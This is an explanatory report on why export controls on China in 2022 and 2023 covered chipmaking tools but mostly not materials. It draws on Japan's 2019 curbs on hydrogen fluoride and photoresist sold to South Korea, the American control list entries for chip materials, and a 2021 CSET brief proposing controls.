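# Why export controls on China covered chipmaking tools and mostly left out materials

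## Chipmaking tools, chipmaking materials and how export controls work

A factory that makes computer chips, called a fab, needs both tools and materials. The tools are the machines that build circuits on discs of silicon. The materials are the discs themselves and the chemicals, gases and patterned plates that the machines work with. The United States began restricting sales to China of the tools that make advanced chips, including chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. The three governments left most materials alone. Yet controls on materials would seem to offer the same kind of leverage as controls on tools, because a fab can't make chips without materials, China imports many of the most demanding ones, and Japanese firms lead the world in several.

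### How a fab makes one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. The fab builds them on a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon that yields anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of chips. The wafer goes through roughly the same steps for each layer. The *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch lithography company, describes these steps in order.

First, a deposition tool lays a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor over the wafer. In the most common method, the tool vaporises chemicals called precursors, and the film grows from the vapour. In another method, called sputtering, the tool fires argon ions at a block of material called the target, and the atoms knocked loose settle on the wafer. CSET (2021), a survey of the chip supply chain by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts the gases and the targets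 among a fab's materials.

Another machine, called a track, then spins the wafer to coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive material that will carry the pattern. Next, the lithography tool shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that holds the circuit pattern for this layer. Lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist, and the tool repeats the exposure across the wafer. In the usual kind of resist, light makes the exposed parts soluble (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). The track then bakes the wafer and washes those parts away with a developing liquid, leaving a stencil of resist on top of the film.

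An etch tool then cuts through the openings in the stencil into the film below, using reactive gases for fine features and sometimes liquid chemicals for coarse ones. On some layers, an ion implanter then drives charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Cleaning tools strip off the leftover resist and wash away debris with very pure wet chemicals, such as hydrogen fluoride. A polishing tool presses the wafer against a pad wet with slurry, a liquid that grinds and dissolves the high spots, until the surface is flat enough for the next exposure. Inspection tools check for faults throughout the process.

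Then the sequence starts again. A chip has dozens of layers, and some memory chips have as many as 175. According to Li, the whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months.

Materials are the wafers, photoresist, photomasks, gases, wet chemicals, precursors and polishing slurries that a fab buys repeatedly to make chips. Most are consumables, meaning inputs that production uses up or wears out quickly. Photomasks fit the category less neatly, because a fab can print a great many wafers through one mask but needs a new set for every new chip design. Many large chipmakers also make their own masks. Components, by contrast, are the parts and subsystems of a tool, such as its light source, its mirrors or the electrostatic chuck that holds the wafer in place, and their main buyers are toolmakers.

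### Types of lithography and why they matter for AI

The industry names each generation of chip technology, or node, by a nominal size in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. Lithography largely determines which node a fab can reach. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a lithography tool can print as k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers other refinements of the optics and the process. Toolmakers have therefore moved to shorter wavelengths. They have also added a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA and so prints finer patterns with the same light.

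The table gives the main types, with the most advanced node that CSET assigned to each in 2021.

| Type | Wavelength | Most advanced node (2021) | Main toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 350 nm | Canon, ASML, Nikon |
| KrF (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 150 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon |
| ArF (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm | 65 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm, through water | 7 nm | ASML, Nikon |
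| EUV (extreme ultraviolet) | 13.5 nm | 5 nm | ASML only |

Chemists formulate each photoresist for one of these processes, so a supplier of KrF resist needs a different product for immersion or EUV tools.

If a fab's tools cannot print a layer finely enough in one exposure, the fab can split the pattern over several. This technique, called multiple patterning, is how immersion tools reach 7 nm. It takes extra masks and process steps, and every added pass uses more resist, gas and cleaning chemicals. A Chinese fab trying to make advanced chips without EUV therefore needs more material for the same chip than a fab that has EUV.

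The effort is worthwhile because a new node packs about twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET policy brief, estimated that chips from nodes older than 16 nm were five times as costly as 5 nm chips, and those from nodes older than 28 nm thirteen times as costly. Companies train and run AI models on very large numbers of chips, so it is hard to overcome a handicap of that size by spending more. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects China to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do. Its *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* attributes much of the gap to the tool controls.

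### How tools and materials differ as goods

A new fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and by IAPS's figures tools account for 70 to 80 percent of that. Lower-end machines cost $5 million to $10 million each, while an EUV machine can cost nearly $400 million. Few machines are sold each year. ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 records sales of 327 lithography systems, 48 of them EUV.

The photoresist market is much smaller. CSET estimated it at $3.3 billion worldwide, about as much as customers spent on EUV scanners alone in 2019. The gap between equipment and materials is narrower across all products. The trade association SEMI (2026) counted $135.1 billion in worldwide chipmaking equipment sales in 2025. Its count for materials (SEMI, 2026), which includes those for packaging finished chips, was $73.2 billion.

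Chipmaking tools last for decades. ASML says about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and some customers resell machines they no longer need. Photoresist gets used up, and Khan compares it to printer ink cartridges. A fab that can't buy new tools can keep running its old ones for years, but if it loses its photoresist supply, it has only its stocks and whatever other suppliers it can find.

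Toolmakers also stay involved with their machines after selling them. Chipmaking machines fill rooms and are easy to damage, so their makers typically help to install them, as Khan notes. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Suppliers of acid or gas have far less to do after delivery, and this difference affects how well a government can police each trade.

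Both tools and materials vary in how specific they are to a node. Lithography tools serve a fairly definite range of nodes, but some other machines are used for old and new nodes alike. Among materials, a photomask is made for one chip design and therefore for one node, and EUV resist is used only in EUV lithography. ArF immersion resist is less specific. Fabs use immersion lithography from around 45 nm down to 7 nm, so a ban on the resist would affect ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. Many gases and wet chemicals are used to make nearly every kind of chip. Wafers are somewhere in between, because almost all fab capacity at 45 nm and below uses 300 mm wafers, and the finest features require the smoothest and purest of them.

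### The legal instruments

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American export rules for civilian and dual-use goods. BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything in the United States, to American-made items anywhere in the world, and to certain goods made abroad, but many of these items need no licence for most buyers.

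A list-based control requires a licence to export an item described on the list, whoever the buyer is. EUV lithography machines are the clearest example. Such lists also include materials. CSET found in an earlier summary that certain masks, resists, gases and wafers were already listed before the 2022 rules.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. A machine that could otherwise be exported freely needs a licence if the Chinese customer is likely to make advanced chips with it, and so do American materials bound for such a customer. End-user controls apply to particular buyers. The best known is the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, including the telecoms company Huawei and the memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua. IAPS reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get round the list, which is a weakness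 of any control that lists buyers by name.

How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials decide applications. They approved most applications under case-by-case review, which CSET says applied to most listed semiconductor items sold to China. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the exporter gives them a reason to approve it. This stricter policy applied to sales to buyers on the Entity List, such as Fujian Jinhua.

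Two further rules extend American authority to goods made in other countries, which matters a great deal when the supplier is Japanese. Under the de minimis rule, the EAR apply to a foreign-made item bound for China if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. A $100,000 instrument is therefore covered if it contains more than $25,000 of such content. For some listed chipmaking tools, BIS has cut the threshold to zero, so a single controlled American integrated circuit can be enough. Photoresist contains no electronics, so it can't be covered on that basis.

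Under the foreign direct product rule, a good made abroad can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. IAPS gives the example of a Japanese toolmaker that would need an American licence to ship a tool to China because it had used American machines, software or chips to build the tool. However, the versions of the rule written for chipmaking equipment exempt shipments from Japan, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that publishes guidance on the subject.

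Those versions also covered only items in category 3B of the American control list, which is for production and test equipment, as the text stood in April 2026. Materials are in a separate category, 3C. The drafters chose this limit and could have written broader versions. The version for supercomputers in China, for instance, can apply to any item that comes from the specified technology or plant and serves the forbidden use.

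Governments coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and inherited Cold War controls on chipmaking equipment. Its members agree on common lists of items to control, and each government then runs its own licensing. In 2019 the Dutch government, at American urging, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, and it didn't need any other member's consent. Adding a new item to the common lists is harder because all 42 members, including Russia, must agree. New controls on chipmaking have therefore come mostly from small groups of governments acting through their national laws.

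### Possible explanations

Several reasons, possibly in combination, could explain why export controls treated tools and materials differently. American law may apply more readily to foreign-made machines than to foreign-made chemicals. Controls may also be easier to enforce on a few hundred large machines than on a steady flow of chemical shipments. The Japanese government may have wanted to protect the sales of Japanese materials firms. Governments may have feared retaliation from China, which in 2019 produced about 96 percent of the world's primary gallium and 84 percent of its tungsten. They may also have feared that a cut-off would push Chinese fabs to buy from Chinese suppliers and help those suppliers improve.

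## 2019: Japan restricts chip materials to South Korea

In 2019, three years before the American rules of October 2022, Japan tightened controls on exports of chip materials to South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's DRAM memory chips. This is the closest precedent for restricting exports of materials to China, and monthly trade statistics record what happened.

The curbs arose from a dispute over forced labour during the Second World War, when Japan ruled Korea. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered several Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work. The Japanese government held that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses exports, announced tighter rules for three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. METI also began to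 remove South Korea from its "white countries", the trusted destinations that face the lightest checks. AFP's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019) quoted the ministry's explanation that export control depends on "international relations of trust".

METI denied that it was retaliating and referred to "inappropriate incidents", which it never described. CISTEC, a Japanese non-governmental body for export control, defended the measure in *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) and tried to work out what the incidents were. One possible incident involved re-exports to China. Japan shipped about 36,800 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in 2018, and Korean companies sent about 4,000 tons on to their own chip factories in China. Korean officials had licensed those re-exports, but CISTEC argued that they also needed Japanese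 licences.

### Which products needed licences

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride, as a gas or dissolved in water, to etch and clean wafers. Fluorinated polyimide is a tough, heat-resistant plastic used mainly in flexible displays, so it matters less here.

Japan already had all three chemicals on its control lists, and METI changed only the kind of licence exporters needed. Until July 2019 they could use bulk licences, which last up to three years and cover many shipments. From 4 July they needed an individual licence for each contract. They also had to apply to METI's head office instead of a local one, according to Baker McKenzie's *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures on exports* (2019). According to CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), each application had to include the contract and a certificate in which the buyer ruled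 out military use and promised to ask before passing the goods on. The standard time limit for a decision was 90 days.

The lists covered very different shares of the trade in the three materials. They covered only the most advanced photoresists, essentially those for EUV lithography, which made up less than 1 percent, by quantity, of the customs category that includes photoresist. Korean fabs could still buy resists for the older KrF and ArF processes without a licence. The lists covered only some newer types of polyimide. Hydrogen fluoride, unlike the other two, is listed because it can be an ingredient of chemical weapons, and its entry covers most of the very pure grade that chipmakers buy.

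### How long licences took and how the curbs ended

METI announced the first licence on 8 August 2019, about five weeks after the change. By November, CISTEC had counted three approvals for EUV resist, which took 30 to 40 days each, and two for hydrogen fluoride gas, which took 50 to 90 days. Polyimide exporters did not apply until mid-September and received their licences in about 15 days.

Japan took longest to approve exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride, the form that fabs mostly use. Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?* reported that METI demanded documents it normally required for countries under United Nations arms embargoes. The producer Stella Chemifa received the first approval in November, more than four months after the rules changed, and its main rival, Morita Chemical, waited longer.

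METI relaxed the rules for photoresist first, giving one company a three-year bulk permit in December 2019 to supply a Korean customer. AP noted that the two countries' leaders were to meet days later, though METI denied any connection. Hydrogen fluoride and polyimide stayed under individual licensing until 23 March 2023, when METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) made all three chemicals eligible for bulk licences again. METI said it made the change because South Korea had improved its own screening, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Chip-Linked Export Controls against S. Korea* (2023). But the change came straight after a summit between the two leaders, and South Korea dropped the World Trade Organization complaint it had brought in September 2019. The timing fits a political bargain at least as well as a technical review. South Korea returned to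 the list of trusted destinations on 21 July 2023.

### What happened to shipments

Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea almost stopped. They fell to 479 tons in July, 83.7 percent less than in June (Japan Times, 2019). In September they were worth only 3.72 million yen, 99.4 percent less than a year earlier (Jiji Press, *Japan Beer Exports to S. Korea Dive to Near Zero in Sept*, 2019). In December they rose to 794 tons, 838 times the November figure (Kwon, *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*). That implies less than one ton in November, and December's total was still little more than a quarter of June's.

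*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) uses Korean customs data to track all three chemicals through the end of 2020. The table shows the value of Korea's imports from Japan as a percentage of the January 2018–June 2019 monthly average, and Japan's share of Korea's imports before and after July 2019.

| Chemical | July 2019 | July–December 2019 | July 2019–December 2020 | Japan's share before | Japan's share after |
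|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 192% | 99% | 110% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 109% | 85% | 83% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17% | 8% | 12% | 42.8% | 10.9% |

(The photoresist shares leave out imports from Belgium.)

Photoresist imports nearly doubled in the month the curbs began. METI had not yet licensed any EUV resist, so Korean buyers must have stocked up mostly on grades that needed no licence. Kim concludes that they feared Japan would extend the controls. Imports then dropped well below normal for about six months and returned to their old level within a year.

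The polyimide figures are hard to interpret because no customs code covers only the controlled product. Estimates of Japan's share of Korea's imports range from 21 to 94 percent, depending on the code and the period.

### How Korean fabs kept running

No source records a Korean fab losing output because it lacked these chemicals. CISTEC had an interest in showing that the measure did no harm, but it quoted South Korea's trade ministry, which said in October 2019 that it had no reports of damage to production. Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported* reached the same conclusion a year after the curbs began.

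*The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey 2019), a working paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission, compared the two sides' possible losses. South Korea imported about $33.6 million a month of the listed chemicals from Japan and exported about $8.4 billion a month of chips and display parts that relied on them. If the trade had stopped completely, Korean firms could therefore have lost about 250 times as much in exports as Japanese suppliers. That ratio is an upper bound because it assumes that all production stops, but it shows why a small trade in chemicals can give a government so much leverage.

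Korean firms' stocks covered the first weeks. Firms typically held one to two months' supply because the chemicals are toxic and awkward to store, according to AnandTech's *Japan's Ministry Approves Shipments of Industrial Chemicals to South Korea*. Photoresist also spoils; Goodman and colleagues put its shelf life at three to six months. Stocks of that size could outlast the wait for an EUV resist licence, but could not have covered the July-to-December gap in Japanese hydrogen fluoride supply.

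Korea replaced some of the missing hydrogen fluoride with imports from other countries. Its imports from Taiwan rose from $0.4 million in June 2019 to $2.6 million in August, still less than half of the $5.6 million a month that Japan had supplied in 2018. Korean producers made up part of the rest. In July 2019 the trade newspaper ETNews judged that Korean refiners had not yet caught up with their Japanese competitors. By January 2020 one of them, Soulbrain, could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of 99.9999999999 percent purity, about the same purity that Stella Chemifa advertises. Samsung announced in September 2020 that it was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

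Mizuho Bank explained in a Japanese-language industry study why Korean chipmakers had not done this earlier. They had known of the risk since at least 2011, when the earthquake in Japan disrupted supplies. But a fab has to stop a working production line to test a replacement, and this was not worth doing until the curbs, because imports from Japan were cheap and reliable. Japanese suppliers were also reluctant to produce in South Korea because they feared losing their technology.

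For EUV resist, Samsung turned to a plant in Belgium, a joint venture between the Japanese supplier JSR and the Belgian research centre IMEC. It reportedly bought six to ten months' supply. METI's licences applied to exports from Japan, so resist made in Belgium did not need one, though Samsung still depended on a Japanese company. Kim found that Japan's resist exports to Belgium rose at the same time as Belgium's sales to South Korea, and suspects that some Japanese resist reached South Korea through Belgium.

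### Estimates of the effect on trade

The chip trade was also changing in 2019 because memory prices were falling and the United States had just put Huawei on the Entity List. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, tried to separate the effect of the curbs from these changes. They used monthly trade data from January 2018 to May 2021 and difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Their comparison group was Japan's exports of the same chemicals to other countries and its exports of related products. To judge whether an effect was larger than chance would produce, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time as if the curbs had hit some other product or destination.

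The curbs cut Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by an estimated 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and the loss persisted into 2021. A second method, which compares these exports with a weighted mix of other trade flows, showed the same pattern. The estimate may be slightly too large, because any hydrogen fluoride that Japanese firms diverted to other customers would have raised trade in the comparison group. This hardly matters, because unadjusted shipments also fell close to zero.

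Makioka and Zhang found no clear effect on Japan's exports of photoresist or polyimide. The licences could still have affected EUV resist, since it makes up such a small part of the customs category. South Korea's resist imports from Belgium are more informative. Their value rose by an estimated 948 percent, mostly because the average price per kilogram jumped. A switch to EUV grades would raise the average price in this way, since EUV resist costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while the resist that South Korea bought from Japan in 2018 averaged about $150.

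Their results for machines deserve more caution. They estimate that Korea's imports of chipmaking tools from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the same quarter, and suggest that buyers held off because they might lack the chemicals to run the tools. But fabs buy few of these machines, and each is very expensive, so postponing one or two orders can greatly change a quarter's total. The slump in the memory chip market had also already given buyers a reason to postpone.

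The two studies differ on what replaced the Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Makioka and Zhang find that Korea's total hydrogen fluoride imports held steady relative to those of other products, which suggests that other foreign suppliers replaced Japan. Kim, using a narrower customs code, finds that imports from China also fell, by about 35 percent, so Korean producers may have supplied more of the replacement.

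### Why hydrogen fluoride and photoresist fared differently

Kim bases his explanation on how much of each chemical South Korea bought from Japan. In his model, fear of a future ban gives a firm a reason to stockpile, while extra paperwork gives it a reason to switch suppliers. The firm stockpiles if Japan supplies nearly everything, as with photoresist, and switches if it already has other suppliers, as with hydrogen fluoride. Simulations of the model reproduce both patterns. However, Kim had to infer how likely firms thought a ban was from counts of news articles, and he fitted the result partly to the import changes that the model was meant to explain.

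The model also treats Japanese supplies as available throughout, but buyers could not import liquid hydrogen fluoride from Japan between July and November. The licences explain much of the early difference, because they covered most chip-grade hydrogen fluoride and hardly any photoresist. They can't explain why hydrogen fluoride imports stayed low through 2020, after METI had begun to approve shipments. By then Korean fabs had already tested alternatives.

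Hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace than photoresist because it is a simple compound that many countries produce, although purifying it is difficult. A photoresist is a complex mixture that the supplier adjusts for each customer and process. According to Goodman and colleagues, a fab needs months to qualify a new one, even if the formula is nominally the same. DuPont and the German company Merck had stopped developing EUV resists and would have needed years to restart. If METI had refused licences for EUV resist and the Belgian plant had not existed, Samsung would have had few other sources of resist for its most advanced lines.

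### Effects on Japanese and Korean suppliers

The curbs hurt Japanese suppliers. Makioka and Zhang collected the accounts of four that made the restricted materials or related chemicals, including Morita. Sales at the parent companies in Japan fell by 2.6 percent in 2019, 2.3 percent in 2020 and 10.3 percent in 2021. Their Korean subsidiaries sold 56 percent more in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018 and doubled their capital investment in 2019, so some of the business moved from Japan to Japanese-owned companies in Korea. Four Korean competitors increased their sales by 39 percent over the same periods. These are company totals with no comparison group, and the Korean firms were already growing before 2019, so they can't show how much of the change the curbs caused. Japan's total exports of hydrogen fluoride did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

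The South Korean government encouraged the shift. In August 2019 it named 100 strategic products and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to produce them at home. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, studied listed Korean companies and found that those able to make the restricted materials added production capacity and sold more, but did not spend more on research. The subsidies were associated with higher profits but not with more research. This fits Mizuho's account that Korean firms already had much of the know-how but had lacked customers willing to test their products. Koo, a public administration scholar at Seoul National University, is more critical of the subsidy programme and argues that ideology shaped its goals more than science did.

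### What the episode implies for China

METI had the legal authority to tighten controls on exports to South Korea with three days' notice, without adding anything to a control list or getting another government's consent. But the same measure would have changed little for China. CISTEC described individual licensing as the normal treatment for many countries and noted that exports to China already went through it smoothly. To put pressure on Chinese fabs, METI would have had to refuse licences or add products to its lists.

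The lack of damage in South Korea also does not show that refusals would do little harm, because Samsung and SK Hynix faced delay and uncertainty, and METI approved their supplies in the end. They could also buy from Taiwan, the United States and Belgium, while a joint control by several governments could cut China off from those sources. How quickly South Korea replaced a Japanese chemical is weak evidence for how fast China could do the same, because Samsung is among the world's most capable chipmakers and had Korean refiners close behind the Japanese leaders.

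Hydrogen fluoride would be an odd material to withhold from China. China produces more of it than any other country, as well as over half of the world's acid-grade fluorspar, the mineral used to make it. Japanese firms bought $230 million of Chinese hydrogen fluoride in 2018, much of it to purify. A Japanese ban would have exploited China's weakness in purification, but China could have responded by cutting off the raw chemical to Japan's refiners.

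Photoresist would give Japan more leverage, but the Korean case did not test restrictions on ArF immersion resist, which the most advanced Chinese production relies on. Japan allowed exports of that resist to South Korea throughout. METI's licences covered EUV resist, which Chinese fabs had little use for because they had no EUV machines.

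## Before October 2022: existing lists and the advice to control materials too

Japan's 2019 licences for photoresist covered only the EUV grades because those were the only grades on Japan's control list. Japan and the United States both base their control lists on the one that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on. Several chip materials therefore needed an American licence for export to China years before October 2022, but the photoresist that China's most advanced fabs use did not.

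### Materials on the American list

Most entries for chip materials on the American list, the Commerce Control List, are in category 3C, under numbers such as 3C002. Most entries that mirror the Wassenaar list carry a "national security" label, and exporters need a licence to send those items to China. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, explains that some purely American entries carry only an "anti-terrorism" label. That label applied to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, but not to China.

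The table lists the main entries for chip materials. The wording of the 3C entries and 3B991 comes from the text in force in August 2026, in *The Commerce Control List* (1996) on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

| Entry | What it covers | Licence for every buyer in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 3C001, 3C006 | Wafers with certain crystal layers grown on them, such as silicon carbide or gallium compounds | Yes |
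| 3C002 | Resists for wavelengths below 193 nm, and some resists for electron-beam, ion-beam and imprint lithography | Yes |
| 3C003, 3C004 | Certain compounds of aluminium, gallium, indium, phosphorus, arsenic and antimony, more than 99.999 percent pure | Yes |
| 3C005 | Highly resistive wafers and crystals of silicon carbide, gallium nitride and similar materials | Yes |
| 3C992 | Positive resists for wavelengths from 193 to 370 nm | No |
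| 3B001.j | Mask blanks for EUV lithography | Yes |
| 3B991.b.2 | Other coated mask blanks larger than 125 mm square | No |
| 1C350 | Hydrogen fluoride | Yes |

None of these entries lists ordinary 300 mm silicon wafers or polishing slurries. The 2026 text also has three newer entries, 3C907 to 3C909, for silicon and germanium refined to almost a single isotope. These materials need a licence for nearly every destination, but ordinary chips do not use them.

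The strict entry for photoresist, 3C002, covers positive resists (the usual kind) optimised for wavelengths below 193 nm, and all resists for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nm. EUV resist, at 13.5 nm, therefore needs a licence. In ordinary chipmaking it is the only resist the strict entry covers, because no fab mass-produces chips with light between 13.5 and 193 nm. ArF resist is made for exactly 193 nm, so it falls under the weaker entry, 3C992, along with KrF and i-line resist. Using ArF resist in an immersion tool doesn't change its classification, and Khan's January 2021 brief for CSET lists ArF immersion resist as uncontrolled for China.

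### How ArF resist left the strict entry

The strict entry covered ArF resist until October 2018. Its limit was 245 nm, just too low to include KrF resist at 248 nm. BIS then lowered the limit to 193 nm in a rule in the Federal Register (2018), the US government's official journal, to implement changes that Wassenaar members had agreed in December 2017. BIS said it wanted the limit for resists to match the one for lithography machines. It expected three fewer licence applications a year, so American companies can't have been shipping much ArF resist under licence.

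The same rule added EUV mask blanks to the list. A mask blank is the plate on which a mask maker writes the circuit pattern, and an EUV blank has layers of molybdenum and silicon that reflect the light. BIS called these blanks "critical materials for EUV lithography", though it listed them with equipment. It expected the change to bring seven more license applications a year. The governments had thought about materials well before 2022. They relaxed the control on ArF resist and tightened the one on EUV blanks because they had set the limit for machines at EUV.

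ArF immersion scanners, the machines that use the uncontrolled resist, could also be exported freely to China. The list covered scanners able to print features of 45 nm or less, with feature size calculated from the Rayleigh formula and a fixed k₁ of 0.35. For the best immersion scanners this gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nm, so the control did not apply to them even though fabs were using them to make 7 nm chips.

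The limit for machines has since changed. The current American entry for immersion scanners uses a k₁ of 0.25, according to eCFR, so the same calculation now gives about 36 nm. The limit for resists is still 193 nm. BIS reasoned in 2018 that the two limits should match, and by that reasoning it would have changed the resist limit too.

Before 2022, American suppliers of ArF resist faced some controls based on the buyer. In April 2020 BIS extended its rules on military customers in China to the items in 3C992, with a presumption of denial. In December 2020 it put Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to sell SMIC any material. Officials presumed denial only for tools uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm or below, and decided other applications case by case. These rules had little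 effect on Japanese resist, because an Entity List entry does not by itself widen the rules on foreign-made goods.

### The Dutch decision on EUV machines

The decision that did most to limit Chinese fabs before 2022 was the Dutch government's choice in 2019 not to renew an export licence for a chipmaking machine, an EUV scanner. SMIC had bought the scanner from ASML in 2018. ASML said it had the necessary licence, but it had a backlog of orders, and the licence expired before the machine shipped. The United States then pressed the Dutch government not to renew it.

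This control was easy to apply because EUV scanners were already on the Wassenaar list and only one company made them. The Dutch government only had to withhold one licence. According to Khan, the decision limited Chinese fabs to the 7 nm node. It also made the control on EUV resist nearly redundant for China.

The United States had recently stopped a Chinese fab in a similar way. When BIS put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, the company had just built a $6 billion memory plant and was still installing its tools. Staff of the American toolmaker Applied Materials left the same day, and engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. The listing also cut off American materials, but losing the tools and engineers is enough to explain the halt, because a plant still installing its machines uses few materials.

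### The CSET proposals of January 2021

In the January 2021 brief, Khan advised the United States and its allies to control both tools and materials to keep China dependent on imported advanced chips. Governments could then deny those chips to the Chinese military and other dangerous users while allowing ordinary commercial sales. Chinese policy had left the country vulnerable to such controls, because 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies had gone to fabs and only 8 percent to makers of tools and materials.

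Khan set out three ways to control tools. Option 1A covered only lithography. The Netherlands would keep blocking exports of EUV scanners, and the Netherlands and Japan would also block ArF immersion scanners. This was simple and precise, because a fab that can't get the lithography machines for a node has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line. But it depended on Dutch cooperation, and it would let China concentrate its subsidies on one kind of machine. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was already working on an immersion scanner, although Khan expected it to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading models.

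Option 1B was a fallback in case the Dutch refused. The United States and Japan would lead controls on other machines, such as advanced etching tools, ion implanters and inspection tools. Many of these are less specific to one process node, so officials would have to judge each sale by the fab it was going to. Chinese toolmakers also had the best prospects of developing these machines themselves, so the controls might not work for as long.

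Option 1C combined the two. It would make China develop many kinds of machines at once. American companies would lose sales too, which Khan thought would make the Dutch and Japanese governments more willing to join.

Option 2, which Khan proposed on top of the tool controls, covered materials. It had three parts:

- **Photomasks:** the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would control advanced masks.
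- **Mask-making tools:** the United States, Japan, Germany and Sweden would keep controlling the electron-beam and laser machines that write masks.
- **Photoresists:** the United States, Japan and South Korea would extend their controls beyond EUV resist.

The proposal was stronger for masks than for resists, because a country that can buy neither advanced masks nor the machines that write them has to develop both. Khan named no comparable machine that resist makers depend on, so a resist control would have to rely on the chemistry being hard to copy. The brief also identified 300 mm wafers as a chokepoint but left them out of its main proposal. The partners needed for wafer controls were Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, not the United States.

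### Where to set the limit

Each option also needed a node threshold, meaning the most mature node at which the controls would apply. Khan compared four.

| Threshold | China's capacity within it | Forecast Chinese spending on tools within it, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Significant | $9.6 billion | Boldest, but China already has substantial capacity |
| 28 nm and below | Small | $7.5 billion | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
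| 16 nm and below | Minimal | $1.1 billion | Highly effective for longer, with little lost revenue |
| 5 nm and below | None | None | Long-lasting, but may affect too little capacity |

Khan considered 28 nm and 16 nm the most sustainable choices, but either would be harder to apply to resist than the brief suggests. The brief argues that officials could easily identify which resists to control because each belongs to one lithography process. However, ArF immersion resist is used at such a wide range of nodes that listing it would in practice set the threshold at 45 nm, the boldest option considered. To set a lower threshold, officials would have to restrict sales based on what each customer makes, as the United States did with its end-use rule from October 2022.

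### Which countries would have to join

Khan recommended controlling an item only if China couldn't make it and every producing country applied the control. Otherwise Chinese customers would buy elsewhere, and the controlling country's companies would lose sales for nothing. Even if officials usually granted licences, requiring them could drive buyers away, because buyers fear delays and refusals.

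One of Khan's examples is the 2015 American ban on supplying Intel processors to China's national supercomputing centres. The centres turned to Chinese-designed chips and used them to build Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2016 to 2018.

Three governments would have to agree to control photoresist. The 2019 dispute between Japan and South Korea suggests that their controls would also have to cover plants abroad, since Samsung got EUV resist from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium, a country not on Khan's list of partners. Khan anticipated the general problem and advised governments to extend controls to their own companies' production in other countries.

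To win over allies, Khan proposed research funding equal to the gross margin that companies would lose, meaning their lost sales minus the cost of making the goods. Chinese fabs would spend an estimated $13.2 billion on tools in 2021, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies held 94 percent of the market. Assuming a 45 percent gross margin and two years of depressed sales, the loss would be about $11.2 billion if the controls covered all Chinese fabs, $6.3 billion with a 28 nm threshold, and $920 million with a 16 nm threshold.

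Khan expected the losses to be temporary because other countries would build the fabs that China could not. ASML's chief executive had made the same point about the blocked EUV machine, saying "we'll ship it to customer C and country D". But the compensation estimate covered only toolmakers, not the Japanese materials companies that would lose sales under option 2.

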